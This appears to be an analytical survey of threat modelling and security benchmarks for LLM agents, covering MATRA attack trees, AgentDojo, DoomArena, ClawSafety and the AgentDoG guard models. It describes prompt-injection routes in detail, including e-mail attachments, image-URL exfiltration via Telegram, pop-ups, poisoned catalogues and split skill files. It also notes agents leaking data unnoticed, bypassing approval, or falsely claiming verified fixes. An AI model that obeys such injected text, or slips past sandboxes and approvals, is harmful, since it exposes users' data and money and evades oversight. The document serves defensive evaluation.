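(This still assumes that the later steps are independent.) The error is general, because the simple calculation from leaves to root does not work when branches share a step (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021, *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*).

The sandbox lowers the total by only a third, from 0.192 to 0.129, because it does nothing about payments. Budde and Stoelinga instead measure the probability of the single most likely attack, which stays at 0.12 with the sandbox in place. The right measure depends on the attacker. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* reports Yager's argument that attackers can rarely try everything, so a model in which they pick their best option is more realistic. That seems right for a burglar, but an attacker can ask for both the payroll file and a transfer in one e-mail with no extra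 effort.

### From assets to a risk score

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, apply attack trees to a single deployed agent. Their method has four stages.

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram showing where information enters, moves and leaves, and where it crosses from trusted to untrusted areas. The analyst also uses the diagram to list assets.

In the second stage, the analyst picks threat sources that have both a motive and a way in, or that cause harm by accident. The owner then rates the harm from losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset as Low, Moderate or High. These ratings are a crude version of the utility function that Owner-Harm requires but never specifies. The worst plausible outcomes become "impact scenarios", such as the theft of customers' personal data from the production database.

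Each scenario is the root of a tree. Below it are objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. Next come techniques for achieving them, and finally vectors, the concrete forms a technique can take in this system. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and injection through a support e-mail is one of its vectors. The analyst takes techniques from published catalogues, including those of OWASP, MITRE and NIST, and finds vectors by following the diagram.

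In the last stage, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill each vector needs, judges how likely the attack is to get past existing controls, and uses a look-up table to combine the two ratings into a likelihood. An objective gets the rating of its easiest vector, and the scenario gets the rating of its hardest objective, since all of them must succeed. Another table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact to give a risk score from 1 (Very Low) to 9 (Very High).

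These likelihoods are expert ratings, not probabilities, which is probably wise. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* quotes Brooke and Paige's warning that in computer security "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events". But the rules for combining the ratings introduce errors. Rating a chain by its hardest step overstates the risk when the chain is long. In the office example it would give 0.3, when the product is 0.12. Rating an objective by its easiest vector understates the risk when there are many alternatives. If ten independent vectors each work 40% of the time, at least one works more than 99% of the time, yet the objective gets the same rating as if there were only one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They advise looking at the full set of vectors as well, but give no formula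 for doing so.

### A booking business that runs on OpenClaw

The worked case is a solo developer who runs an online booking platform and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. It reads and answers customers' support e-mails, runs commands, browses the web, edits files, and has full access to the production database. By default, it has no sandbox. Van hamme and colleagues find seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of which they rate High for impact. They report scores for three of the scenarios in detail:

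| Scenario | Source | Controls | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | None | Very High (9) |
| | | Docker sandbox without network access | Very High (9) |
| | | Sandbox, e-mail allow-list and output cleaning | Moderate (3) |
| Heavy queries bring the platform down | Competitor | None | Very High (9) |
| | | Limits on queries | Moderate (3) |
| Corruption of booking records | Accident | None | High (6) |
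| | | Read-only database access | Moderate (3) |

In the data-theft scenario, a customer sends a support e-mail whose attachment contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. Docker, which runs programs in an isolated container, stops the agent from sending the records with a shell command. But OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the container, so the agent can still e-mail them. It can also put them in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which sends the records to whoever owns the address. The sandbox blocks only one of several routes, so the score stays at 9, much as the most likely attack on the office assistant stayed at 0.12.

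Van hamme and colleagues reduce the score to 3 by adding a list of permitted e-mail recipients and a filter that removes suspicious addresses from the agent's replies. The list is less convincing than the filter because the attacker is a customer, and the agent's job includes replying to customers. A list that lets the agent answer support requests would also let it send the stolen records to the attacker. The e-mail route would then remain open, and the score would stay at 9, unless somebody checked the replies.

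The accident is the more unusual scenario, because traditional attack trees contain only deliberate acts. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out "unpaid". The command cancels paid bookings too, customers get cancellation notices, and the payment software tries to issue refunds. In the tree, "unexpected LLM behaviour" replaces manipulation by an attacker. The office assistant's split invoice, which did not fit neatly into any STRIDE category, would belong here.

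Read-only access to the database prevents this accident, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. Van hamme and colleagues also list human confirmation before a change takes effect, which is more practical for such tasks. The agent may also be able to bypass the read-only restriction. Its workspace includes a settings file with production database credentials, and if those allow changes, the agent could use them instead of its own restricted account.

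The accident's scores also depend on how MATRA assigns impact ratings. In the impact table, accidental corruption of the database is rated Moderate and deliberate corruption High. MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating from any source, so the accident is scored as High. With its own Moderate rating, the accident would score 4 instead of 6 without controls, and 2 instead of 3 with read-only access.

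Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what an agent can do works better than trying to block injections, since the agent has to read customers' e-mails. The argument is sound, but the scores add little evidence for it because they come from the analysts' judgement about each control, not from attacks on a running system.

### Trees that include the defences

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi model a healthcare assistant with attack-defence trees, in which defences are nodes attached to the steps they make harder. The three roots are interference in medical procedures, leaks of health records, and loss of access to those records. Each attack has a precondition (some foothold in the system) followed by an execution step.

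They replace expert ratings with scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. For each leaf they look for a publicly catalogued flaw that resembles the step and use its exploitability,

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI.$$

The four factors reflect how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to cooperate. A higher $E$ means an easier attack. As in MATRA, a node takes the maximum $E$ of its children when any one of them is enough, and the minimum when all of them are required. The analyst applies impact only at the root, so that a branch can be reused under different goals without counting the damage twice.

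For prompt injection that interferes with medical care, they compare four sets of defences:

| Defences | Foothold | Injection | Whole path | Final score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' machines | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Guardrails on prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect all footholds and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

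This makes defences easier to compare than in MATRA, because each has a stated effect on a stated factor and a cost level from 1 to 4. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that human approval, which has the highest cost level, doesn't improve the score once all the footholds are protected. They see this as a way to avoid redundant defences. But this result follows from taking the minimum. If the numbers were probabilities and the analyst multiplied them, making the injection harder would reduce the risk however well protected the footholds were.

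The scores also barely separate the threats. Before any defences, 13 of the 15 attack branches score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi say the numbers are mainly for ranking and comparison, and that the trees show differences the scores don't. The scores are most useful for comparing defences on one path, since with 13 branches tied they are little help in deciding which path to fix first.

One of MATRA's rules can make a system look safer when an analyst finds more ways to attack it. The complexity of the injection step depends on whether most of the footholds are easy or hard to gain, and a tie counts as hard. Four of the five footholds are easy. If an analyst found three more that were hard to gain, the resulting tie would lower the injection step from 3.89 to 2.22 and the final score from 7.5 to 5.9.

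### When a branch is missing

Under more ordinary rules, a branch missing from the tree doesn't affect the computed risk. Suppose the firm connects its payment tool but doesn't add the payment route to its tree. With the sandbox in place, the tree still gives 0.015, but the correct figure on the same invented numbers is 0.129, almost nine times as high. Because the error comes from the missing route, better estimates for the existing leaves wouldn't correct it.

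The healthcare tree may have a gap of this kind. Its injection step includes poisoned entries in an outside knowledge base, but only after the attacker has gained one of the five footholds, such as a stolen login or a hijacked machine. Someone who can edit the knowledge base may not need any of them. If that attack had its own branch and kept its pre-defence value of 3.89, protecting all five footholds would leave the final score at 7.5 instead of reducing it to 5.3.

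Schneier conceded in 1999 that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack", and suggested having someone else add to the tree, possibly over several months. Shostack (2014) adds that nobody can know how many nodes a branch should have. An analyst who never thinks of pouring liquid nitrogen on a safe and hitting it with a hammer will not find that attack by inspecting the tree. Shostack recommends checking the tree against the literature, a library of attacks, or STRIDE.

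MATRA builds in such a check by having the analyst consult catalogues, but the catalogues have gaps as well. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw in February 2026 listed seven techniques as new. One of its cases doesn't fit the structure of MATRA's trees. A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet and could read the passwords for connected applications from a configuration file. In MATRA, an attack on confidentiality must achieve two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out. If the developer's interface were exposed in this way, an attacker could read the passwords without manipulating the model. Adding a new vector under either objective wouldn't capture this attack, so the analyst would have to add an alternative to the pair.

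Van hamme and colleagues accept that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues, but they argue that the hierarchy makes gaps "localizable" because the analyst can see at once which objectives and scenarios a new technique affects. This works well for a new way to hide an injection, which goes under an existing technique and requires a few new ratings. It works less well for the exposed interface, or for a new tool that puts a new asset at risk and so needs a new root. The paper sets no schedule for redrawing the trees and names no event other than a new technique that should prompt it. Schneier goes further and advises recalculating after any change to the system as well as after the discovery of a new vulnerability. The firm knows when it connects a payment server, so it can recalculate then, but it has to wait for someone to find and publish new vulnerabilities.

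## DoomArena: a threat model written as test settings

In MATRA, an expert rates the likelihood of an attack. To measure how often an attack works, testers have to run it many times against a working agent, and run it again when the agent gets a new tool. Retesting takes less work when they can reuse more of the old test.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Zhang and Jiang's defence did badly, with this in mind. The first version, from June 2024, simulates four environments: an office suite with e-mail, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, and a bank. Each environment has a state, such as the contents of the inbox, and tools that read or change that state. Parts of the state that an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an e-mail, contain blanks for the attacker's text.

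AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. It pairs every user task with every goal in the same environment, which gives

$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629$$

security cases. Because of the pairing, one new goal in the office suite, which has 40 user tasks, adds 40 cases. A new attack is a function that takes a goal and returns the text for each blank, so it works with every existing case. A new environment is much more work, since someone has to write its state, tools and tasks by hand.

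A small program checks whether the agent completed each user task, and another checks whether the attacker achieved each goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report usefulness and security separately, using the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of cases where it completes the user's task despite an attack, and the attack success rate. Without the first two numbers, an agent that does nothing would look perfectly secure. More capable models tended to be easier to attack in their tests. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection worked.

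These exact checks can give misleading results. One attack counts as successful only if the agent both books the most expensive hotel in Paris and e-mails the user's personal information to an outsider. GPT-4o often did one but never both, so its attack success rate is 0%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports problems with the usefulness checks as well. Some injections overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill. One Slack task counted as failed if the right person received an extra message along with the right one. Correcting such cases raised GPT-4o's task success under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, with no change to the agent.

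### A gateway and three settings

AgentDojo can only test tasks written inside it. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built *DoomArena*, mainly at the software company ServiceNow, to attack agents in environments that developers already used. The framework puts an "attack gateway" around an existing environment and has no tasks of its own.

Many test environments have a `reset` command, which starts a run, and a `step` command, which carries out the agent's next action and returns the result. The gateway has the same two commands, so it can replace the original environment without any change to the agent. When the agent calls `step`, the gateway can insert malicious text into the web page, database entry or user message that it returns.

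Testers then write the threat model as a configuration with three fields. The attackable component is the part of the system the adversary controls, such as the user or a product catalogue. The attack choice sets what the adversary puts there, which can be a fixed sentence or the output of a language model that reads the conversation and adapts. The success filter is a program that checks whether the attack worked, for instance by testing whether the browser opened a certain address.

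For the read-only office assistant and the doctored e-mail, the configuration might look like this (the names are invented):

```
AttackConfig(
    attackable_component = {"type": "incoming_email"},
    attack_choice = HiddenInstruction(goal="state a false account number"),
    success_filter = AnswerDiffersFromRegister(),
)
```

When the firm connects the payment tool, it can keep some of this:

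| Part | What the firm can reuse | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Mailbox, files and supplier register | A simulated bank account and payment tool |
| Gateway | The code that alters incoming e-mail | Code that alters the payment server's descriptions and results |
| Attackable component | Incoming e-mail | The payment server |
| Attack choice | The hidden instruction's wording | A new goal: transfer money to the fraudster |
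| Success filter | The check on account numbers in answers | A check for payments to anyone not on the approved list |

Boisvert and colleagues show that adding a new attackable component, in their case poisoned product reviews, takes only a few lines of code in the gateway. That is an advantage, but most of the work for the office assistant would be building the simulated bank and writing the new success filter, which the framework can't supply.

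The split invoice doesn't fit this format because it involves no adversary, so the firm has nothing to enter for the attackable component or the attack. The firm could write a filter that detects two payments for one invoice and run it with an empty attack, but the resulting "attack success rate" wouldn't measure an attack. The format also has no field for assets or assumptions, so the configuration would stay the same even if the firm stopped having a clerk approve each payment.

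### Which agent was safest?

Boisvert and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024. They used two existing test suites. τ-Bench simulates customer service for an airline (50 tasks) and a shop (115 tasks). WebArena contains working copies of websites, including a Reddit-style forum (114 tasks) and an online store (192 tasks). The attacks on WebArena were advertising banners and pop-ups containing instructions that the agent reads but a human visitor doesn't see. These are the attack success rates without any added defence, in per cent:

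| Setting and adversary | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: malicious customer | 29.3 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| Shop: poisoned catalogue | 34.8 | 17.4 | 39.1 |
| Shop: both of these adversaries | 70.8 | 69.2 | 39.5 |
| Forum: banner | 80.7 | 48.2 | 60.5 |
| Forum: pop-up | 97.4 | 94.7 | 88.5 |
| Forum: banner and pop-up | 98.2 | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| Online store: banner | 35.4 | 25.0 | 40.6 |
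| Online store: pop-up | 92.7 | 71.3 | 42.7 |
| Online store: banner and pop-up | 92.2 | 86.5 | 97.4 |

Claude had the lowest attack success rate against the malicious customer and the pop-ups, and GPT-4o mini had the lowest against the poisoned catalogue and the banners. But GPT-4o mini completed only 19.7% of the shop tasks without an attack, compared with 67.2% for Claude, so some of its apparent safety probably comes from its inability to do the tasks. Boisvert and colleagues therefore compare agents on attack success and task success together, and find that no agent is best on both under every threat model.

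The case is weaker between the two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude. GPT-4o beat Claude by 4.3 points on the catalogue and 5.2 points on the store's banners, but a different sample of tasks could easily reverse gaps of that size. Claude led by 26.6 points against the malicious customer and by 50 points against the store's pop-ups.

Boisvert and colleagues also use Claude to illustrate how much the threat model matters. They write that switching from a malicious customer to a malicious catalogue requires only minor configuration changes and raises the attack success rate from 2.7% to 39.1%. However, the 2.7% comes from the airline tests and the 39.1% from the shop tests, where the agent also ran under a different prompting strategy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threat model.

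In 18% of the shop cases with the poisoned catalogue, Claude finished the customer's task but also gave away the customer's details, so the customer would see no sign that anything had gone wrong. The pop-ups reduced task success to zero for all three models, which a user would notice.

### Two defences

The first defence was Llama Guard, a small safety classifier that sorts messages into 14 categories. It caught none of the attacks on τ-Bench. Boisvert and colleagues had set it to flag only one category, misuse of a code interpreter, to avoid too many false alarms. A request for a customer's name and postcode in a poisoned catalogue isn't an obvious case of that misuse. The failure of this configuration is little evidence about guard models in general.

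A GPT-4o judge instructed to look for unsafe content did better. It reduced the success rate of the poisoned catalogue attack from 34.8% to 8.7% against GPT-4o and from 39.1% to 11.3% against Claude. On WebArena, it reduced the success rate of every attack to 0%. But the judge stops the whole run when it detects an attack, so task success under attack was also 0% in every WebArena setting. Anyone who can buy a banner could therefore stop the agent from working. The success filter doesn't count this as a successful attack because it only checks whether the agent opened the attacker's address.

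### Later tests used stronger attackers

In October 2025, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DoomArena, used it to add data-stealing attacks to τ-Bench. The attacks succeeded 56.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o. The success rate fell to 0% when a second language model rewrote each tool result to remove suspicious instructions.

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Gemini 3 Pro on the shop tasks and found that attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence. PiGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, lowered this to 5.6%, but it also lowered task success without an attack from 73.6% to 55.1%. The paper's own defence removes untrusted text only when that text influences the agent's next action more than the user's request does. With this defence, the attack success rate was 3.7% and task success was 71.0%.

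The figures 34.8%, 56.1% and 88.9% don't form a trend, because Kim and colleagues gave the attacker much greater powers. Their attacker is a language model that reads the whole conversation and can overwrite or delete catalogue entries. The researchers don't report task success under attack because the agent often can't finish the customer's task once the information it needs is gone. All three figures come from "DoomArena on τ-Bench", but this name doesn't specify how strong the attacker is, so anyone comparing the results has to check the attack's code or description.

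### Do attacks reinforce one another?

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that attacks often work better in combination. Some increase is to be expected even without reinforcement. If the store's banner and pop-up worked independently against Claude, the OR rule from attack trees would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.406)(1 - 0.427) \approx 0.66.$$

The measured rate was 97.4%, so the two attacks clearly reinforced each other. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini gives 78.5%, against a measured 86.5%. For GPT-4o it gives 95.3%, but the measured rate was 92.2%, slightly lower than for the pop-up alone. On the forum, pop-ups alone succeeded so often that the rate could hardly increase. The evidence for reinforcement on WebArena therefore comes mainly from one model on one site.

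The figures for the shop are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's rate rose from 34.8% with the poisoned catalogue to 70.8% when the customer was also malicious, but Boisvert and colleagues calculated the combined rate only from runs in which both attacks took place. If the agent came across the poisoned text in only half of the catalogue runs, 34.8% of all runs would be 69.6% of the runs in which the attack could have worked, which would account for almost all of the increase. Claude's rate showed no real increase.

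DoomArena also reports that both attacks tended to succeed together when the customer wanted to cancel an order and to fail together when the customer wanted to return a product. The paper describes this as possible interference between the attacks, but cancellations could also make each attack easier on its own.

### ClawSafety's one-channel rule

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It tests personal agents such as OpenClaw, the assistant from MATRA's worked case. The attacker can place adversarial content in exactly one of three channels: a skill file (instructions that the agent follows), an e-mail that appears to come from a trusted colleague, or a web page. The benchmark covers five professional settings, with eight cases for each combination of setting and channel, for a total of 120 cases.

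This rule lets testers know which channel a successful attack came through. Averaged over all tested configurations, attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time through skill files, 60.5% through e-mail and 38.4% through web pages. A firm can use such rates to decide which channel to restrict first, but they also depend on the attacks used, which differ by channel. Wei and colleagues needed 23 rounds of design before a web attack worked.

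The rule also keeps the benchmark small. Each setting has eight attacks for each of three channels, or 24 single attacks. Allowing combinations would add 192 pairs of attacks from different channels and 512 triples with one attack from each channel. Across the five settings, that would add 3,520 cases to the existing 120, each with a conversation of up to 64 turns.

The rule leaves out attackers who use several channels at once, such as a fraudster who e-mails the clerk a new account number and puts up a web page that confirms it. If testers had followed the same rule with Claude on DoomArena's online store, they would have found a worst rate of 42.7%, not 97.4%. The rule is also looser in practice than it sounds. Wei and colleagues explain that their working e-mail attacks depended on supporting material elsewhere in the agent's workspace, because the agent compared the e-mail with other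 files and rejected unsupported claims. An attacker who can only send an e-mail could not plant that material, so the e-mail figure may be too high for such an attacker.

Testing one channel at a time also differs from testing one item at a time. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) presents 213 attacks, each spread across several skill files (3.25 on average). The benchmark includes only cases where three experts all agreed that removing any single modification made the harmful behaviour disappear. All the modifications are in skill files, so they could count as a single channel under ClawSafety's rule. But a firm that tested each altered file separately, with the other files in their original state, would find nothing wrong with any of them.

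### Did anyone extend them?

The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST and outside the original project, extended AgentDojo to create AgentDojo-Inspect, according to the catalogue entry *AgentDojo-Inspect source code (GitHub)*. NIST says this version fixes bugs, adds attacker goals that involve stealing large amounts of data from the office suite, and adds a terminal environment for testing whether an attacker can run code remotely. The original project adopted the new goals and most of the fixes, but NIST doesn't say whether it adopted the terminal environment.

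By October 2025, Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted 949 security cases in AgentDojo. Pairing eight new goals with the office suite's 40 user tasks would produce exactly the 320 extra cases, so NIST's additions may well explain the growth. If so, the benchmark grew by about half without covering a new kind of workplace.

Some new settings have appeared under other names. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a 2026 prompt-injection benchmark that covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. Researchers also still use AgentDojo's original four environments. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses them to test 13 models from six providers.

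Adding new attacks can change how effective a defence appears, even when the tasks stay the same. The rewriting defence that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested had a perfect score against AgentDojo's standard attack. They then added injections disguised as harmless background information, and after that used a language model to revise failed attacks based on feedback from the defence. The total attack success rate on the Slack tasks rose from 0% to 30%.

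DoomArena has grown too, but mostly through its own team and their collaborators. On the project's website, Boisvert and colleagues report tests in OSWorld, which simulates a desktop computer. Pop-ups succeeded against GPT-4o in 78.6% of cases and against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22.9%. The team also added an e-mail agent, the closest thing in the project to the office assistant. The later τ-Bench work by Bhagwatkar and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues shares at least one author with the original paper. *FocusAgent* (2025) reuses the banner and pop-up attacks and adds a banner that replaces the agent's task with a similar one.

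The code repositories show a similar difference. In about August 2025, the open-source tracker Ecosyste.ms listed AgentDojo with 254 stars (users' bookmarks), 65 forks (copies that others can modify) and 36 releases. In about October 2025, it listed DoomArena with 39 stars, 4 forks and no releases. The DoomArena entry also counts 20 events involving proposed code changes, but doesn't show who proposed them. AgentDojo's head start of about a year explains some of the gap. The numbers may understate how much people extend DoomArena, because a firm that writes a gateway for its own payment system has little reason to publish it, and doing so would show attackers what the firm tests for.

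## AgentDoG: one set of labels extended to new kinds of agent

A DoomArena filter can detect a payment to the wrong account because a tester knew in advance what to look for. Someone reading the record of a real run has to work out what went wrong, and needs labels that also apply to other kinds of agent.

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory propose such a vocabulary in *AgentDoG*. They trained a small language model, also called AgentDoG, to read a complete trajectory and decide whether it is safe or unsafe. The model can also give an unsafe trajectory three labels. The accompanying test set, ATBench, measures how well such "guard models" judge complete trajectories, not how often agents misbehave.

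### Three questions instead of one list

Many lists of agent risks put prompt injection and unauthorised access side by side. Liu, Ren and colleagues object that these answer different questions. Prompt injection is a way for a risk to enter, while unauthorised access is something that may follow. One incident can involve both, so anyone using a flat list has to choose between two correct labels. Their scheme has three axes instead: where the risk came from (risk source), how the agent went wrong (failure mode), and what damage followed (real-world harm). If $S$, $M$ and $H$ are the lists of risk sources, failure modes and harms, a diagnosis takes one category from each:

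$$(s, m, h) \in S \times M \times H.$$

Here is how two runs of the office assistant might come out:

| Axis | Doctored e-mail leads to a transfer | £8,000 invoice split to evade the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Indirect prompt injection | Inherent agent or LLM failures |
| Failure mode | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Real-world harm | Financial and economic harm | Financial and economic harm |

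The split invoice did not fit naturally into STRIDE or DoomArena's configuration. In AgentDoG, its labels differ from the fraud's only in the source, which seems right. The harm label is slightly imprecise because the firm owed the money, but its definition includes unauthorised transactions.

The axes are harder to keep separate than they look. *AgentDoG* uses unauthorised access as an example of real-world harm in its introduction and, in the next section, as an example of how a risk shows up in the agent's behaviour. A sample output in the paper also lists "Improper Tool Use", a failure mode, as the harm, though this is probably a slip. The axes, which Liu, Ren and colleagues call orthogonal, are separate questions with correlated answers. For example, a run labelled "unauthorised information disclosure" will usually have privacy harm as well.

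*ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) allows only one primary label per axis, as Nickerson's definition of a taxonomy requires. Annotators choose the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the dominant unsafe behaviour and the principal consequence. If several labels fit, they choose the one most central to the causal chain. This keeps the totals simple but loses information. If a single e-mail obtains both the payroll file and a transfer, annotators record only one of the two harms.

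The original scheme has 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, which makes

$$8 \times 14 \times 10 = 1{,}120$$

combinations. Adding a failure mode creates 80 more, adding a harm 112, and adding a risk source 140. Many of these will be implausible, but someone still has to decide which ones to test.

### New categories for OpenClaw and Codex

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) extended the scheme to OpenClaw and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It added categories for risks that the old ones couldn't describe precisely, and refined old categories that still applied.

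| Axis | Before | Added for OpenClaw | Added for Codex | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | Unclear identity of sender or session; contaminated memory or session state; compromised skill or plug-in; exploited platform or tool vulnerability; misread priority among policies | Instructions hidden in repository material; compromised software dependency or MCP server | 15 |
| Failure mode | 14 | Bypassed approval; action beyond the intended scope; harmful chain of harmless tool calls; message or file sent to the wrong place; unsafe unattended automation | Destructive changes to the workspace; unsafe shell command or script | 21 |
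| Real-world harm | 10 | Compliance, legal and auditability harm | None | 11 |

The new harm category fits the split invoice better than financial loss does, because it covers breaches of approval rules even when the action looks contained. If payments above the cap need someone's consent, an annotator would probably also change the failure mode to "bypassed approval". So two of the three labels on an old run could change.

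The 15 additions bring the number of labels from 32 to 47, which an annotator can learn. The number of combinations triples, to 3,465.

Most of the redefinition concerns Codex. "Corrupted tool feedback" now explicitly covers misleading results from builds and tests. "Unauthorised information disclosure" covers passwords in repositories and settings files, and "inaccurate, misleading, or unverified information" covers an agent's false claim that it has verified a fix. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels' titles and original definitions word for word and puts the new meanings in notes beside them. The three axes, the safe-or-unsafe verdict and the method for generating test cases also stayed the same.

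That method starts from the labels. The researchers pick a category on each axis, along with an outcome and some tools, and language models then write a trajectory to match. This lets the researchers cover rare risks deliberately, but the number of cases in a category doesn't measure how often real agents fail that way.

### The test sets and the scores

ATBench now has 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, in which agents use 1,954 different tools. ATBench-Claw, the OpenClaw version, has 500 trajectories, 204 safe and 296 unsafe. ATBench-Codex also has 500, split evenly between safe and unsafe.

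The figures below are the percentage of safe-or-unsafe verdicts that were correct. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports the figures for the AgentDoG 1.5 models and all figures on the original ATBench. The rest come from Yang and colleagues. "4B" means four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Guard model | ATBench | ATBench-Claw | ATBench-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B | 64.0 | 87.2 | 82.2 |
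| AgentDoG 1.5 4B | 72.4 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B, unified | 78.4 | 87.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.8 | 83.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 58.1 | 74.4 | 64.6 |
| Flagging every run as unsafe | 49.7 | 59.2 | 50.0 |

(The last row follows from the make-up of the sets.)

Accuracy on the three axes is available only for the original ATBench. AgentDoG 1.5 4B named the right risk source for 75.2% of unsafe trajectories, the right harm for 62.9%, and the right failure mode for only 27.5%, so it got all three right at most 27.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much larger general model without this special training, scored 33.6%, 30.2% and 13.5% on the same axes. Random guessing among the 14 failure modes would score about 7%. The "unified" model, which gives both verdicts and diagnoses, had the best verdicts in the table but scored only 24.1%, 28.4% and 9.5% on diagnosis, so a model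 can evidently give good verdicts without explaining them well. The team says it did not tune this model carefully for diagnosis.

### Are the results still comparable?

Liu, Li and colleagues say results remain comparable across settings at the level of the three axes, because every set uses the same three. They don't test this, and on the two new sets they score only the verdict, as do Yang and colleagues.

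Even the verdicts are hard to compare. Almost every model that appears in both papers did better on the new sets than on the original, although the new sets contain risks that the old scheme had no names for. One exception was the guard model ShieldAgent, which did worse on Codex. The most likely explanation for the higher scores is that the new trajectories are easier to judge, so a guard that scores 64% on general agents and 87% on OpenClaw agents isn't necessarily better at recognizing OpenClaw's risks.

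The two new sets also differ in their share of unsafe cases, so a guard that flags everything gets nine points more on OpenClaw than on Codex. It is more informative to separate the true positive rate (the share of unsafe runs that a guard catches) from the false positive rate (the share of safe runs it wrongly flags). Yang and colleagues' scores imply these counts:

| Guard model | Unsafe runs caught, Claw | Safe runs flagged, Claw | Unsafe runs caught, Codex | Safe runs flagged, Codex |
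|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B | 275 of 296 | 43 of 204 | 230 of 250 | 69 of 250 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 226 of 296 | 27 of 204 | 98 of 250 | 7 of 250 |

Both models are less accurate on Codex, AgentDoG because it raises more false alarms and Llama because it misses most of the unsafe runs.

Yang and colleagues break the verdicts down by category and find Codex harder mainly where agents run code or report on their own work. But these figures cover only unsafe runs, so a guard that flags everything would score 100% in every category. Llama-3.1-8B nearly does this, flagging 248 of the 250 unsafe Codex runs and 224 of the 250 safe ones.

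### When an old label gets narrower

Under the original scheme, a malicious instruction hidden in a README, the file that introduces a software project, counts as indirect prompt injection, which covers malicious instructions in documents the agent observes. In ATBench-Codex, it falls under a new category for repository material, and the old label applies only to the remaining cases, such as instructions in outside documentation.

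Suppose a guard catches 90% of injections on web pages and 50% of those in README files (the numbers are invented), and a test has equally many of each. The guard catches 70% of indirect prompt injections under the original definition but 90% under the Codex definition, which excludes the README cases. The score rises even though the guard and the attacks are the same. The change in what the label covers is easy to miss because its title and description are kept word for word.

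Adding the README cases back before comparing is a simple remedy here, but the overlap between failure modes is harder to fix. The Codex note on "insecure interaction or execution", an inherited category, mentions running untrusted repository scripts, fetched installers and shell commands that break the runtime policy. The new category "unsafe shell / script execution" covers nearly the same actions, since it includes shell commands, repository scripts, installers and fetched code that are unsafe or untrusted. Two careful annotators could put the same run in different categories, and the rule about the main causal chain wouldn't help them because both labels describe the same step in it. Written rules for borderline cases, like those that accompany Cisco's taxonomy, would help.

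Comparisons between the two versions are safer when they use broader groups. The risk sources fall into four families: the user's input, what the agent observes, its tools, and its own failings. Each of the seven new sources belongs to one of these families, so a README attack counts as an observation in either version. This comparison is coarser, but the families mean the same thing in both versions.

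### How reliable are the labels?

Four language models from different developers labelled all 500 trajectories in the first release of ATBench. The models disagreed about the verdict on 227 of them. Two experts then reviewed each of those, and a third expert settled any disagreements. People also spot-checked a fifth of the remaining trajectories.

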